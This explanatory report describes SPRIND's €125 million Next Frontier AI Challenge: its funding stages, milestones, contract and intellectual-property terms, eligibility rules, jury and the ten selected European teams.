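# SPRIND's €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge

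## SPRIND and the case for European AI labs

The Next Frontier AI Challenge is a 24-month competition in which ten European teams use public money to test new kinds of artificial intelligence. SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, runs it with a budget of €125 million and takes no shares in the teams' companies. A jury eliminates teams at two points, and SPRIND hopes that up to three teams will finish as companies able to raise about €1 billion each from outside investors. The teams started in July 2026, and SPRIND (2026) scheduled the first stage to end in February 2027, so there are no results yet as of December 2026.

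The Challenge has a budget of €125 million and is the first step in a larger programme, the Next Frontier AI Initiative. SPRIND announced both in *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025), which describes the Initiative as five to seven years of funding, company building and help with later investment rounds, with the aim of creating at least three European labs. The blurb for a SPRIND podcast episode, *#117 Mirko Holzer und Johannes Otterbach* (2025), mentions a much larger sum, a commitment to "raise and spend 3 billion Euros" on three labs. That matches three rounds of €1 billion, and most of that money would have to come from others.

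The programme has also expanded beyond AI models. SPRIND's *An initiative that defines our future* now lists three challenges in the programme, covering AI, robotics and health data. The robotics challenge supports up to 15 teams, with up to €90 million over 36 months.

### A state agency built to take risks

SPRIND is a GmbH, a German limited company, wholly owned by the federal government, which founded it in Leipzig on 16 December 2019. According to a later evaluation by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI and the consultancy Technopolis, the government's reasoning was that German industry is good at improving existing products but weak at developing and selling products that replace them. The evaluation is an annex to the federal government's June 2026 answer to a parliamentary question, *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026). That answer is also the fullest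 public account of SPRIND's finances.

For its first four years, the agency had little freedom in how it funded projects. According to SPRIND's 2023 statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, putting substantial money into a project required it to set up a wholly owned subsidiary and pass on a repayable loan that it had first requested from the ministries. The research minister at the time compared this to jumping with lead on your feet. The evaluators thought the method produced research companies with no commercial business, which were then hard to sell or bring to market.

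Parliament changed the terms with the SPRIND Freedom Act of December 2023, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023). SPRIND can now:

- award funding in its own name;
- make loans, including loans that convert into shares;
- buy up to 25 percent of a company without asking the federal government (above that, the finance ministry decides);
- manage up to 30 percent of its innovation funds itself, if the budget provides for it, so that the money does not lapse at the end of the year;
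- pay its staff more than comparable federal employees where it has compelling reasons.

The research ministry still supervises the agency, but the act focuses that supervision on sound procedures and economical management rather than individual funding decisions. According to the German government, the supervision involves no performance indicators. SPRIND reports its figures every quarter to a supervisory board of up to ten members, which includes representatives of three ministries and usually two members of parliament.

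SPRIND does not buy shares as part of the Challenge, but the law would let it invest in a winner afterwards. In such deals, the agency always invests alongside a private investor, usually on the same terms.

SPRIND's funding has grown quickly. The government reports investments of €259 million for 2024 and €401 million for 2025. The evaluators put the 2024 budget at about €220 million and the staff at about 80. The two 2024 amounts presumably cover different things. In *The vision* (2026), SPRIND called the Challenge its largest ever. Spread evenly over two years, the Challenge's €125 million would come to about a sixth of the 2025 investment figure per year.

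The Challenge also departs from SPRIND's usual subjects. By April 2026, energy and medicine each accounted for about a quarter of the funding SPRIND had committed, and software for about 4 percent. All of SPRIND's competitions together made up roughly 15 percent.

### How a Challenge differs from a grant

The state gives an ordinary research grant without a claim to anything in return, but then checks the spending closely. Recipients of SPRIND's own research grants submit a written report, a numerical account of expenses, and lists of receipts with the originals attached.

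A Challenge is legally a purchase. It is a form of pre-commercial procurement, in which a public body orders research and development from several competitors at once, before any product exists to buy, so the competition's official page, SPRIND's *1st stage of the Challenge*, lists the sums "plus VAT". Teams report their progress at the end of each stage, show how they spent the money if SPRIND asks, and keep the rights to what they invent.

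Outside its competitions, SPRIND has ended funding for only three projects because they missed milestones or contractual duties. In a Challenge, however, teams drop out after every stage by design, so the agency can start with more long shots than it could afford to fund to the end.

The evaluators judged the format effective, and participants found it more flexible than grants, but many universities and public research institutes barely knew it existed. The evaluators' main worry was that the market may never pick up the results if SPRIND does not connect teams with other funders during and after a Challenge. The €1 billion target looks like an unusually ambitious attempt to address that worry, since it makes follow-on investment part of the competition's stated purpose.

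SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), the slides for an applicants' webinar on 12 May, lists nine Challenges and seven Funken (German for "sparks"), which are shorter and smaller competitions, since 2021. Together they had drawn more than 800 submissions, and SPRIND had funded more than 130 teams, 40 of which were still competing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI to design AI* that SPRIND launched another challenge in September, jointly with the new Dutch agency NADI, to cut the design time of AI chips from years to weeks.

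Those figures measure activity, and there is less evidence about outcomes. By the end of April 2026, SPRIND had funded 314 projects across all its forms of support. It gave no further money to 172 of them, more than half, after reviews concluded that their breakthrough potential could not be realised. An agency with a mandate to back risky ideas should have a high failure rate, so this proportion is weak evidence of whether SPRIND is doing well or badly.

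A more useful source is a December 2025 survey, to which 162 of 235 project teams replied. Of those, 81 had earned revenue, and all the projects together reported about €71 million in revenue for 2025. The teams had also attracted an average of about €2.80 in private capital for each public euro. These figures are self-reported, and the teams that did not reply may well have done worse. Even if accurate, the ratio is far below the 24 to one that the Challenge would need for three rounds of €1 billion on €125 million.

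### What a frontier lab builds

"Frontier AI" means the best AI that exists at a given time. SPRIND uses "frontier AI lab" for a commercial company that does leading research, trains its own foundation models and sells products built on them. Its usual examples are OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A university group that publishes excellent papers does not qualify, nor does a company that builds an app on another company's model.

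A foundation model is a large neural network that a lab trains on broad data, such as text, images and computer code, and that the lab or its customers then adapt to many tasks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples. Most of the expense comes from this initial training, and everyone who later builds on the model depends on its owner for access, price and terms, which is the starting point for SPRIND's worry about dependence.

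Most large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into small units and calculates how much each unit's meaning should depend on each of the other units available to it. A word's meaning can therefore depend on another word many pages earlier. These calculations run in parallel on specialised chips, which allowed labs to keep building bigger models.

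They also found that performance improved fairly predictably as they added data, computing power and weights. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Labs could therefore buy much of their progress, which favours those with the most capital.

The last concept is the S-curve, in which many technologies improve slowly at first, then fast, then level off as they approach their limits. Propeller aircraft followed this pattern, and the first jets began a new curve. A latecomer to a mature curve has to catch up on everything the leaders have already learned. The leaders' advantage is smaller at the start of a new curve, because much of what they know and own may not carry over.

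### The diagnosis and the leap

Jano Costard, who heads SPRIND's Challenges, and Johannes Otterbach, a former OpenAI researcher who co-initiated this one, both think Europe's weakness lies between the laboratory and the market. "We don't lack in the research pedigree," Costard told Euronews, as Min reported in *'We have no time to waste'*. According to Costard, Europe lacks the ability to turn research into companies and products. In SPRIND's *This initiative exists to bring Europe back to the table* (2026), Otterbach says Europe has strong research and strong adoption but lacks the layer of development work that connects them.

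If that is right, Europe's growing use of AI makes the problem worse, because each new user is another customer of an American or Chinese supplier. SPRIND lists industry, healthcare, public administration and security as the sectors at risk. It has since added science, arguing that biology, medicine and physics increasingly rely on AI, so a continent without its own systems would also fall behind in discovery.

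SPRIND is seeking only partial independence. Otterbach said a team could rent computing power from a large American cloud company if that was the best option, because access to computing should not decide who gets to take part. The company and its model would be European, but the hardware could be someone else's, at least for now.

SPRIND rejects the idea of building a European version of what the leading labs already sell. Costard's reason is that copying what those labs did five years ago means ending up five years behind. Costard also told Euronews that Europe "cannot try to compete with today's Anthropic" and has to create abilities that current methods cannot produce.

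The €125 million would not go far towards training a rival to today's best models, and Costard calls it a first step. But it might develop several unproven ideas far enough for investors to see whether any deserves billions. The webinar slides therefore rule out projects that rebuild established models, make existing designs modestly more efficient, or rely on scale as their main idea.

SPRIND lets applicants choose what should succeed today's language models, and neither man names a successor. Otterbach has offered examples: thousands of small models that work together on hard problems, robots that manufacturers can retune for different production lines, and AI that speeds up drug discovery and materials science. Costard points to industrial data, manufacturing know-how and privacy-focused AI as European strengths.

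A new S-curve is much easier to recognise in hindsight, which leaves a gap in the reasoning. SPRIND's December 2025 announcement offered no evidence that the present curve is flattening, and a leap is worth less if the old approach keeps improving. Otterbach's test of success is for three teams to have commitments of about €1 billion each by autumn 2028, which would show that investors believe in the technology but not that it works.

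European AI companies can evidently raise large sums, which complicates one part of the case. In 2026, in the months before SPRIND named its teams, AMI Labs in Paris raised more than $1 billion, and two London companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, raised $1.1 billion and $650 million respectively. Otterbach welcomed the news and argued that Europe needs thirty such bets, with Europeans holding the majority of the shares. This differs somewhat from the original claim, since the shortage he describes is of attempts and European ownership more than of capital.

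### From Copenhagen to the ten teams

SPRIND presented the plan on 3 December 2025 at EurIPS in Copenhagen, a European conference officially endorsed by NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. To let some teams start early, it ran two Funken before the main competition, with deadlines on 15 January and 15 February 2026, according to Mörsch in *SPRIND*. From March to May, its staff toured seven European cities to recruit applicants, as it had announced in *Next Frontier AI Launches at EurIPS in Copenhagen* (2026).

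Applications for the Challenge opened on 30 April 2026. Tech.eu's *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms* (2026) appeared that day, as did a report by the German news agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung (2026). SPRIND published its own article on 7 May and held the webinar on 12 May. Costard told Min that the agency expected several hundred to thousands of applications. The deadline was noon on 1 June. Applicants pitched to the jury on 24 and 25 June, and SPRIND named the ten teams on 17 July.

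Tech.eu and Min both wrote about SPRIND launching the Challenge. They were describing the application period, since SPRIND had already announced the competition in December and no team started work under it until July.

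## Funding stages, milestones and contract terms

The ten teams that started in July 2026 are competing for six places in the second stage, and those six will then compete for three places in the last. The stages get longer and the money per team rises, as SPRIND set out in its May 2026 webinar:

| Stage | Teams | Length | Maximum per team | Maximum in total | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
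| 1 | 10 | 7 months | €3 million | €30 million | February 2027 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 months | €8 million | €48 million | October 2027 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 months | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | July 2028 |

The three totals add up to €124.5 million, just under the advertised €125 million. They are maximums, since SPRIND's official competition page, *Next Frontier AI*, puts "up to" before every number of teams and every amount.

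A team that gets through all three stages can receive €26.5 million. If SPRIND fills every place and pays every maximum, four teams will receive €3 million each, three will receive €11 million each, and the three finalists will receive €26.5 million each, or 64 percent of the money. If every team had the same chance, an entrant could expect 3 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 15.5 = €12.45 million.

A team that stays in the competition receives about €430,000 a month in Stage 1, €1 million in Stage 2 and €1.7 million in Stage 3, so SPRIND risks less than a quarter of the €125 million before it first eliminates teams.

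Some teams had also received earlier funding. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Concepts*, one of the Funken that preceded the Challenge, offered up to €200,000 each to as many as six teams, then up to €300,000 each to as many as five. SPRIND presumably paid for this separately, because it could have cost €2.7 million and only half a million euros was left over from the three stages.

### What each stage must show

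Stage 1 tests whether each team's idea has promise. Each team entered with a "frontier hypothesis", its central claim about how its approach could surpass current AI. By February, the team should have first evidence for that claim, for example in a technical report or a paper published before peer review.

A team should also have built models or code that hint at a "scaling dimension" or at "emergent phenomena". A scaling dimension is something a lab can increase to make its system predictably better, such as data, computing power or the number of weights in today's language models. A team with a different approach needs its own equivalent. Without one, there is little reason to think that €1 billion would buy a much better system than €10 million. Emergent phenomena are abilities that appear only in larger versions of a system.

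The other Stage 1 milestones are organisational. SPRIND wants a revised plan for Stage 2, a research process that can grow, new contacts in science and industry, and an account of how the team used its resources. This account includes "FinOps controls", which track and limit the team's spending on cloud computing.

SPRIND seems to have softened the first test. On the Initiative's website in early 2026, it expected teams to have validated their core hypotheses at small scale after six months, with credible evidence that the system would scale. In the webinar slides, it asks for "first" proof points and a "potential" scaling dimension after seven months. The softer test is more realistic for a new research group but leaves more to the jury's interpretation.

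In Stage 2 the teams have to start working like companies. By October 2027 they should have production-ready engineering, a fast route from experiment to product, growing datasets of their own, the beginnings of long-term computing deals, and serious conversations with corporate research departments. They should also have "validated or falsified" their scaling dimensions, so a negative result counts as meeting the milestone. A team that disproved its main idea would still need a very good replacement to stay in the challenge.

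Stage 2 also requires the first "technical secrets". The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026) describes these as proprietary insights that give a lab a meaningful performance advantage. SPRIND wants them to produce a five- to tenfold improvement on relevant measures, which might be the energy or amount of data a system needs. This is the only numerical target in the published milestones.

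But the teams help choose what to measure. The application form, SPRIND's *Participate in the Challenge*, asked each applicant which indicators and benchmarks it would use to track its progress. Letting teams choose measures is hard to avoid when one works on robots and another trains a model on the weights of other networks. However, the jury then has no common scale for comparing them, and a tenfold gain on a measure a team chose itself may not matter much to anyone else.

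Stage 1 encourages preprints and open-source code, which conflicts somewhat with Stage 2's reward for knowledge that competitors do not have. A team that publishes its best idea in January 2027 will need another, unpublished idea by October.

The three teams in Stage 3 must build a prototype of the system they originally promised and have users testing it, either directly or by connecting their own software to it. The teams should also understand their scaling laws, apply several technical secrets, and have their first long-term industry partnerships and a secure supply of computing power.

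They also need an "investment-grade data room", an organised collection of the documents that large investors check before investing, such as accounts, contracts, technical results and proof of who owns the code. SPRIND's website described the intended result of the 24 months as "labs with pilots", so the winners do not need a mature business by July 2028.

None of the published milestones includes a safety evaluation, such as a test of whether a model would help with a cyberattack or ignore its operators' instructions. The application form mentions safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) only as one example of a research direction. According to the slides, the call for applications and the contracts set the final conditions, so those documents could still require safety testing. But SPRIND has published detailed expectations about cloud spending and investor documents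 and none about safety testing, which suggests that safety is not a large part of how it plans to judge progress.

### How a team continues or leaves

At the end of each stage, the jury recommends whether a team should continue, change course or stop, based on the team's technical reports, evidence for the milestones and updated plan. In the slides, these are "go / pivot / stop" decisions made by the jury, but on the official page the jury's role is to "assist" SPRIND, which awards the contracts. SPRIND has not defined how far a team can move from its original idea and still count as changing course.

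Meeting every milestone does not guarantee a team a place in the next stage. The jury chooses the teams with the greatest potential for a breakthrough, and at most six can advance from Stage 1, even if eight do well.

The best available guide to the detailed procedure is SPRIND's *Teilnahmevereinbarung* (2025), the participation agreement for another SPRIND competition, a Funke on stopping hostile drones. Much of the agreement is general, but SPRIND has since revised its intellectual property terms, and the Next Frontier AI contract may differ in other ways too.

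Under that agreement, a team submits a report seven days before the selection meeting. In it, the team describes its work, states whether it reached its goal, and lists the resulting intellectual property. A team that wants to continue adds a work plan, any changes in personnel, and a price for the next stage.

Teams have no right to advance or to have the next stage take place. SPRIND can end the competition if too few teams remain, if it runs out of budget, or if the technology has matured so far that further work no longer counts as research and development. The early Next Frontier AI website also reserved SPRIND's right to change, postpone or cancel the Challenge if it failed to secure funding or regulatory approval. In July 2026, a team could therefore count only on its Stage 1 contract, worth up to €3 million. The other €23.5 million depends on the jury and, to a lesser extent, on SPRIND's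 budget.

### Why SPRIND buys research

The Challenge is legally a pre-commercial procurement and must comply with European state aid law, which broadly forbids governments from giving selected companies an advantage that distorts competition. A purchase at market terms is much easier to defend against a complaint than a gift of €26.5 million to one AI company, because the state receives something in return.

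The drone agreement defines this kind of purchase using a 2007 communication by the European Commission. Companies develop their solutions in competitive stages and share the risks and benefits with the buyer under market conditions. The buyer must keep the research separate from any later purchase of finished products in commercial quantities, so a company that wins the competition gets no preference if a public authority later wants to buy its product.

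This form of contract is also relatively quick. In a notice on TED, the EU's register of public tenders, the buyer for an unrelated German research project relies on an exemption that takes such research contracts outside ordinary procurement law. SPRIND told applicants that money would be available within days of selection.

SPRIND probably agrees a fixed price with each team in advance, based on the team's cost estimate, and the team bears the risk of having miscalculated. The agreement for SPRIND's drone competition works this way, and BIOPRO, a development agency in the state of Baden-Württemberg, describes the same arrangement for SPRIND's related competition in robotics. In the drone competition, SPRIND paid half of each stage's money at the start and the rest two weeks later, though the first stage lasted only five weeks.

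Teams can combine SPRIND's money with venture capital and other grants, as long as two public funders do not pay for the same costs. If SPRIND terminates a drone contract for good cause, the team has to repay what it received for that stage, minus the value of any useful work. The listed causes include substantially changing the promised work without SPRIND's consent, but not a disappointing result.

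### Who owns the results

The teams own the results they produce. SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026) on intellectual property defines results to include code, data and knowledge developed for the competition, which presumably covers trained model weights. Teams also keep what they owned before they joined and what they develop outside the competition.

SPRIND gets limited rights in return, which make the deal a purchase. If SPRIND asks, a team must give it non-exclusive permission to use the results and the associated rights. SPRIND may use, study or develop the results only for its own purposes. It can also require a team to deposit copies with a third party, so that SPRIND keeps access if the company becomes insolvent.

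If a team fails to bring its results to market, SPRIND can require it to grant other companies non-exclusive licences on fair and reasonable terms that the team and the licensee negotiate. This right ends three years after the participation agreement ends. According to the FAQ, SPRIND can also require the team to transfer ownership of the unused results to it free of charge. The webinar slides mention the licences but not this transfer.

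These terms are better for teams than the old ones. The drone agreement allowed SPRIND to exploit results commercially and to demand licences for third parties even if the team was selling its product successfully. SPRIND dropped the first right and narrowed the second in March 2026, shortly before applications for the Challenge opened.

It is unclear how the new time limit on SPRIND's right to demand licences fits with the rest of the contract. The drone agreement gave teams five years to commercialise their results. If the Next Frontier AI agreement kept that period, SPRIND's right would expire two years before a team could officially have failed to commercialise. Presumably the new agreement has a shorter deadline or defines failure differently.

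All teams get the same terms and cannot negotiate them. SPRIND says it has never commercially exploited, further developed or later bought the results of a competition, except where they were open source, but that this record does not bind it in future. An investor considering a successful lab would probably worry little about a public agency's right to use the technology internally. The right to take ownership matters only if the lab leaves the results unused.

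Two other obligations could affect a lab more. Before publishing, a team must check whether its results can be protected and file for protection if necessary. This delays the preprints SPRIND encourages in Stage 1, but publishing first can make an invention impossible to patent.

The other obligation covers deals with companies from outside the EU. Under the drone agreement, a team must give SPRIND three months' notice before merging with such a company, selling itself to one or transferring the rights in its results to one. SPRIND then considers the effect on European security and strategic autonomy, and the deal needs its written approval. If a team goes ahead with a merger or takeover that SPRIND has found harmful, SPRIND can demand the intellectual property.

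A clause like this would give SPRIND some control over whether a publicly funded lab stays European, even though SPRIND holds no shares in it. The clause would need adapting, because the drone agreement treats Britain and Switzerland as foreign, and two of the ten teams are British and two are Swiss. The wording covers takeovers and transfers, so it apparently would not stop American investors from buying a large minority stake.

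### Help beyond the money

When SPRIND announced the programme in December 2025, it promised ten teams 24 months of computing, infrastructure and "MLOps" support (help with the engineering needed to train, run and monitor models). Only three teams will stay in the Challenge that long. The €125 million budget also covers computing. SPRIND planned to negotiate bulk deals with computing providers, preferably European ones, and to fund the teams directly if that failed. The application form therefore asked each team what type of chip it needed for Stage 1, for how many hours, and from what source.

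The current Initiative website has a section for companies that supply the teams. A good bulk discount could significantly help a team with €3 million, but SPRIND has not published prices.

SPRIND also provides coaching, a company-building programme and introductions to experts and possible partners. These introductions increasingly come through a network of "advocates". SPRIND's *The people and institutions building this with us* divides them into well-connected individuals, public institutions, investors and large companies, with at most 30 in each group. The public institutions are supposed to meet the labs twice a year to discuss policy and regulation.

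The corporate part started on 23 September 2026, two months into Stage 1. To join, a company normally needs annual revenue above €500 million and a concrete use for frontier AI. It must also be willing to run a multi-year pilot with a lab, consider investing in the lab later, or contribute data or a place to test the lab's systems. Members include a large engineering group, a reinsurer, a logistics company and the IT arm of the retailer Schwarz Group, which runs its own cloud service.

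In return, SPRIND offers these companies early access to the technology and direct influence on how the labs evaluate it, including on "safety requirements". Any safety tests the labs face during the Challenge may therefore come from prospective customers. A manufacturer has good reasons to check that a robot will not injure its staff or stop a production line, but less reason to pay for research into dangers that fall mostly on other people.

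The investor group is meant to prepare the final rounds. Members must manage at least €100 million, or €500 million for private equity firms and similar investors, and be realistically able to join rounds of €50 million or more. The site lists 24 members, 15 of them from Germany, and many specialise in young companies.

SPRIND tells investors that the state pays for the riskiest phase and that they can enter at "the first institutional round". But in its July press release, SPRIND encouraged teams to raise private money before, during and after the Challenge, and a team that does so may already have institutional shareholders by 2028.

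### The status of the €1 billion

Each winner would have to raise the €1 billion from public and private investors, as it is not part of the Challenge's budget. These investors would presumably want shares in return, whereas SPRIND takes none for its Challenge funding. SPRIND does not guarantee the €1 billion, and wrote on its early website that neither it nor its partners had any obligation to provide or secure a particular amount, though they would make "reasonable efforts" to help.

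The webinar's overview of the stages lists "~ 1B € per team" after the €15.5 million for Stage 3, which makes it easy to misread as the next payment. The website described the figure as the order of magnitude that each winner should be able to raise, and compared it to a very large first major funding round for an American start-up.

SPRIND accepts some responsibility for the outcome, saying on the same website that it would not have done its job if the winners lacked a very likely path to such a round by the end of the challenge. It promised a team working on financing from the first day, and the advocate network and data rooms are also meant to help with financing.

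If SPRIND buys shares in a winner after the Challenge, new private investors must provide at least 30 percent of the funding round, according to SPRIND's booklet on funding instruments (2026). In principle, SPRIND and others could provide up to €700 million of a €1 billion round. But SPRIND invested €401 million across all its projects in 2025, so it could cover only a small part of three such rounds.

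Labs could also run short of money between the end of Stage 3 in July 2028 and the large funding rounds SPRIND expects to support that autumn. A lab spending €1.7 million a month by then would need several million euros from elsewhere to keep its staff and computers while it negotiates.

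## Who could apply and how ten teams were chosen

A team could apply before it had a company, but SPRIND said in its May 2026 webinar that applicants needed a European legal entity, such as a German GmbH or a French SAS, by the time the money arrived. The lab also had to be "effectively headquartered" in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Israel or a member of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). This requirement presumably stops an American company from qualifying through a small European subsidiary.

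Neither condition concerns who owns the company. A lab in Paris with mostly American shareholders could apparently apply, although Otterbach wants Europeans to own most of the shares in such labs.

SPRIND wrote on its website in early 2026 that it wanted teams, not "lone geniuses or random consortia", and that existing start-ups could apply as they were. In its *Call for applications*, Cyber Valley, an AI and robotics network in south-western Germany, also tried to reach Europeans working abroad who might be ready to return.

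SPRIND reported in July that applications came from more than 30 countries. Labs could be headquartered in only 33 countries, so nearly every eligible country may have had an applicant. SPRIND's announcement did not give the number of applications, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

### What SPRIND ruled out

In the webinar, SPRIND listed six kinds of proposal that it did not want:

- small improvements to transformers that do not lead to fundamentally new abilities;
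- copies or derivatives of established models, such as OpenAI's models, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen;
- modest efficiency gains, for example from better quantisation (storing a model's weights with fewer digits) or leaner routing in a "mixture of experts" (a model that uses only some of its parts for each input);
- conventional agents, in which an existing language model uses tools and works through a task in steps, unless the system as a whole is new;
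- fine-tuning for one field, such as training an existing model further on legal documents, without a more basic innovation;
- "brute-force scaling" as the main idea, which means using the same design with more data and more chips.

Except for the ban on copying established models, these exclusions allow work that is new enough. A team could therefore build on transformers. One of the chosen teams wants to make large language models much more efficient by training a model on the weights of other networks. This is close to the excluded efficiency work, except that SPRIND expects a "leap" from it. It is hard to know whether an efficiency gain will be modest or large before the idea is tested, so the jury had a lot of discretion.

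SPRIND was less specific about what it did want. The official page lists four examples: new model designs, new ways of training, new modalities (types of data a model works with) and systems of many cooperating AI agents. The early website also mentioned world models, which predict how an environment will change, and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, were another example.

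On the same website, SPRIND told applicants that they could "optimize and scale SOTA architectures" (SOTA means state-of-the-art). By May, it described incremental optimisation as "deliberately out of scope". The full texts suggest that the two statements are consistent. On the website, SPRIND also required a credible path to frontier-level abilities and warned that European teams would lose on cost and speed if they tried to catch up on the current S-curve. It described all the terms there as indicative.

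SPRIND was already writing about "leapfrogging" when it announced the Initiative in December 2025, and it excluded "the incremental development of existing models" from its first AI Funke, which closed to applicants on 11 January. SPRIND therefore seems to have tightened its wording more than its aims. Even so, a team with a clever plan for scaling up a familiar design might have felt welcome early in the year and discouraged by May.

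### Four criteria and a tenfold promise

SPRIND told applicants that the jury would use four criteria:

| Criterion | What the jury considers |
|---|---|
| Approach | Whether the idea could start the next S-curve or would only improve the current one |
| Implementation | Whether the work plan is realistic and its milestones are concrete and measurable |
| Team | Technical depth, operational skill and evidence of systems the team has already shipped |
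| Economic viability | The value for money of the budget, the commercial potential and the chance of attracting more funding |

The slides give no weights for the criteria, which can conflict. For example, a new university group with a radical idea will often have shipped less than a start-up with a conventional one.

SPRIND's *Meet the jury* suggests that the idea matters most, since the jury is supposed to focus on breakthrough potential rather than list weaknesses. The jury asks whether a team that works well and then receives serious investment could build a lab that shifts the global frontier. A team that would produce something useful but "regional or derivative" does not advance. The jury thus assumes the later investment, even though a team's ability to attract it is part of the fourth criterion.

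According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), each team also had to present an approach that promises at least a tenfold improvement on at least one essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy consumption or the ability to learn continuously. SPRIND's webinar slides do not include this requirement, though the full call for applications may.

Suppose a robot needs 10,000 demonstrations to learn to pack a box correctly 95 percent of the time. With ten times the data efficiency, it would need 1,000.

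A tenfold gain in data efficiency usually cuts mistakes by less than tenfold, because extra data brings diminishing returns. If every tenfold increase in data cut the robot's errors by a fifth, the new method with all 10,000 demonstrations would perform like the old one with 100,000, and the failure rate would fall only from 5 to 4 percent. Data efficiency is therefore most valuable where examples are scarce or expensive, as they often are in robotics and medicine.

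A tenfold improvement in continuous learning is harder to define. A team could count how many new tasks its system learns before it loses a tenth of its skill at the old ones, but the result would depend heavily on which tasks the team chose.

Teams also did not have to demonstrate the required improvement before they entered, only propose an approach that promised it. The Stage 2 milestone for October 2027 is a five- to tenfold gain, so a team could apparently meet it while falling short of its original promise.

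### The jury

Ten people chose the teams, including two professors. Neil Lawrence teaches machine learning at Cambridge, and Søren Hauberg of the Technical University of Denmark led the creation of the EurIPS conference, where SPRIND announced the Initiative. Philipp Herzig is chief technology officer of the German software company SAP, and Yu-Ting Kuo is a former corporate vice president at Microsoft. Markus Wulfmeier, previously at Google DeepMind, is chief scientist of the robotics company Nomagic, and Pim de Witte runs the AI lab General Intuition.

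The other four are Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit in San Francisco; Daniel Dippold, who runs EWOR, a programme for start-up founders; Andreas Köpf, an AI researcher and engineer; and Otterbach. In June, SPRIND still listed only de Witte and Hauberg as confirmed jurors on the Initiative's website, so many applicants probably did not know who would judge them.

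Otterbach co-initiated the Challenge, co-leads it and sits on its jury. He told SPRIND that his job includes helping teams build their labs. His experience at OpenAI is useful for judging the teams, and he is only one of ten jurors. But he has an interest in the Challenge looking successful, which could make it harder for him to recommend funding fewer teams than the rules allow.

Wulfmeier and de Witte work in fields close to those of some teams. Wulfmeier works for Nomagic, which works on robots, and de Witte for General Intuition, which works on AI that reasons about space and time. As jurors, they may see the confidential plans of future competitors. SPRIND's description of how the jury works does not mention conflicts of interest, although its contracts with the jurors may cover them.

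In interviews, SPRIND asked each juror what a real breakthrough would look like. Herzig gave the most concrete answer, in SPRIND's *A breakthrough, in my view, would be evidence of a different capability*. He described a system that matches today's leading models on core tasks with 10 to 100 times less computing power. He also suggested a design that makes verifiable reasoning or long-term planning practical for businesses. Matching today's models is easier than competing with those of 2028, because the leading labs will keep improving.

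In SPRIND's *The window matters now because those bets haven't been locked in yet*, Wulfmeier similarly said he would accept a tenfold improvement in data or computing efficiency, or a training method that does not depend on ever more data. He and Herzig added that the team must turn its result into a lasting lab, which Wulfmeier considers the harder test.

In SPRIND's *There's a window of two or three years*, Duettmann says she wants a result that forces the leading American and Chinese labs to revise their assumptions about frontier AI. Wulfmeier used almost the same words, so the two answers may not be entirely independent. But Duettmann was the only one of these four to include a safety result. One of her examples is alignment that people can verify directly, instead of inferring from a system's past behaviour that it will do what they intend.

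Lawrence's description in SPRIND's *Europe has the right democratic foundations*, "Unimaginable today, but obvious in retrospect," gives a jury little to look for in February 2027, though it may well be true of many breakthroughs.

Duettmann also praised the Challenge for giving teams two years of basic research before anyone asks them to commercialise. That description does not fit the published milestones, which require production-ready engineering by October 2027.

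SPRIND also asked the jurors about the responsibilities of people who build foundation models. Duettmann thinks their obligations are closer to those of a drug company or an airline than a software vendor. She wants labs to undergo tests they did not design, let outsiders try to make their models misbehave, and disclose what data they used. She also wants them to invest more in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as their models become more capable. She thinks power should remain spread widely enough for someone outside a lab to object effectively.

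Wulfmeier also called for external evaluation and said that speed and care are compatible. Herzig focused on what business customers need, including traceable data, legal compliance from the start and governance that can withstand an audit. Lawrence argued that AI has such general uses that the law will inevitably lag behind its effects, and he recommended humility.

Duettmann and Wulfmeier could ask teams about external testing at the February selection, which would partly make up for the lack of a safety evaluation in the published milestones. But it would be hard to eliminate a team for missing a test SPRIND had not required.

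### The ten teams

SPRIND named eight of the ten teams on 17 July. Three of the ten come from Germany, two each from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and France, and one from Italy. SPRIND also described the teams' approaches and university origins, but it did not say which country, approach or university belonged to which team. Cyber Valley published more about the two teams from its own network, Ontic Labs and Feyer.

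| Team | Country | Origin | Founders | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontic Labs | Germany | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, University of Tübingen, Tübingen AI Center, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Omid Taheri, Mikel Zhobro, Wieland Brendel, Georg Martius, Gerard Pons-Moll | Foundation model for the physical world |
| Feyer | Germany | Mario Krenn's research group, University of Tübingen | Jonathan Klimesch, Sören Arlt, Mario Krenn | AI that designs industrial hardware |
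| UMA | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | AI for robots |
| Aionic Labs | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Language models joined to time series |
| Weight Space Labs | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Model trained on the weights of other networks |
| Continuous Intelligence | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement |
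| Paradigma | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement |
| After Labs | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement | Not in announcement |
| Unnamed team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Unnamed team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

According to SPRIND, the group also includes spin-outs from Oxford, ETH Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, and founders who used to build AI at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

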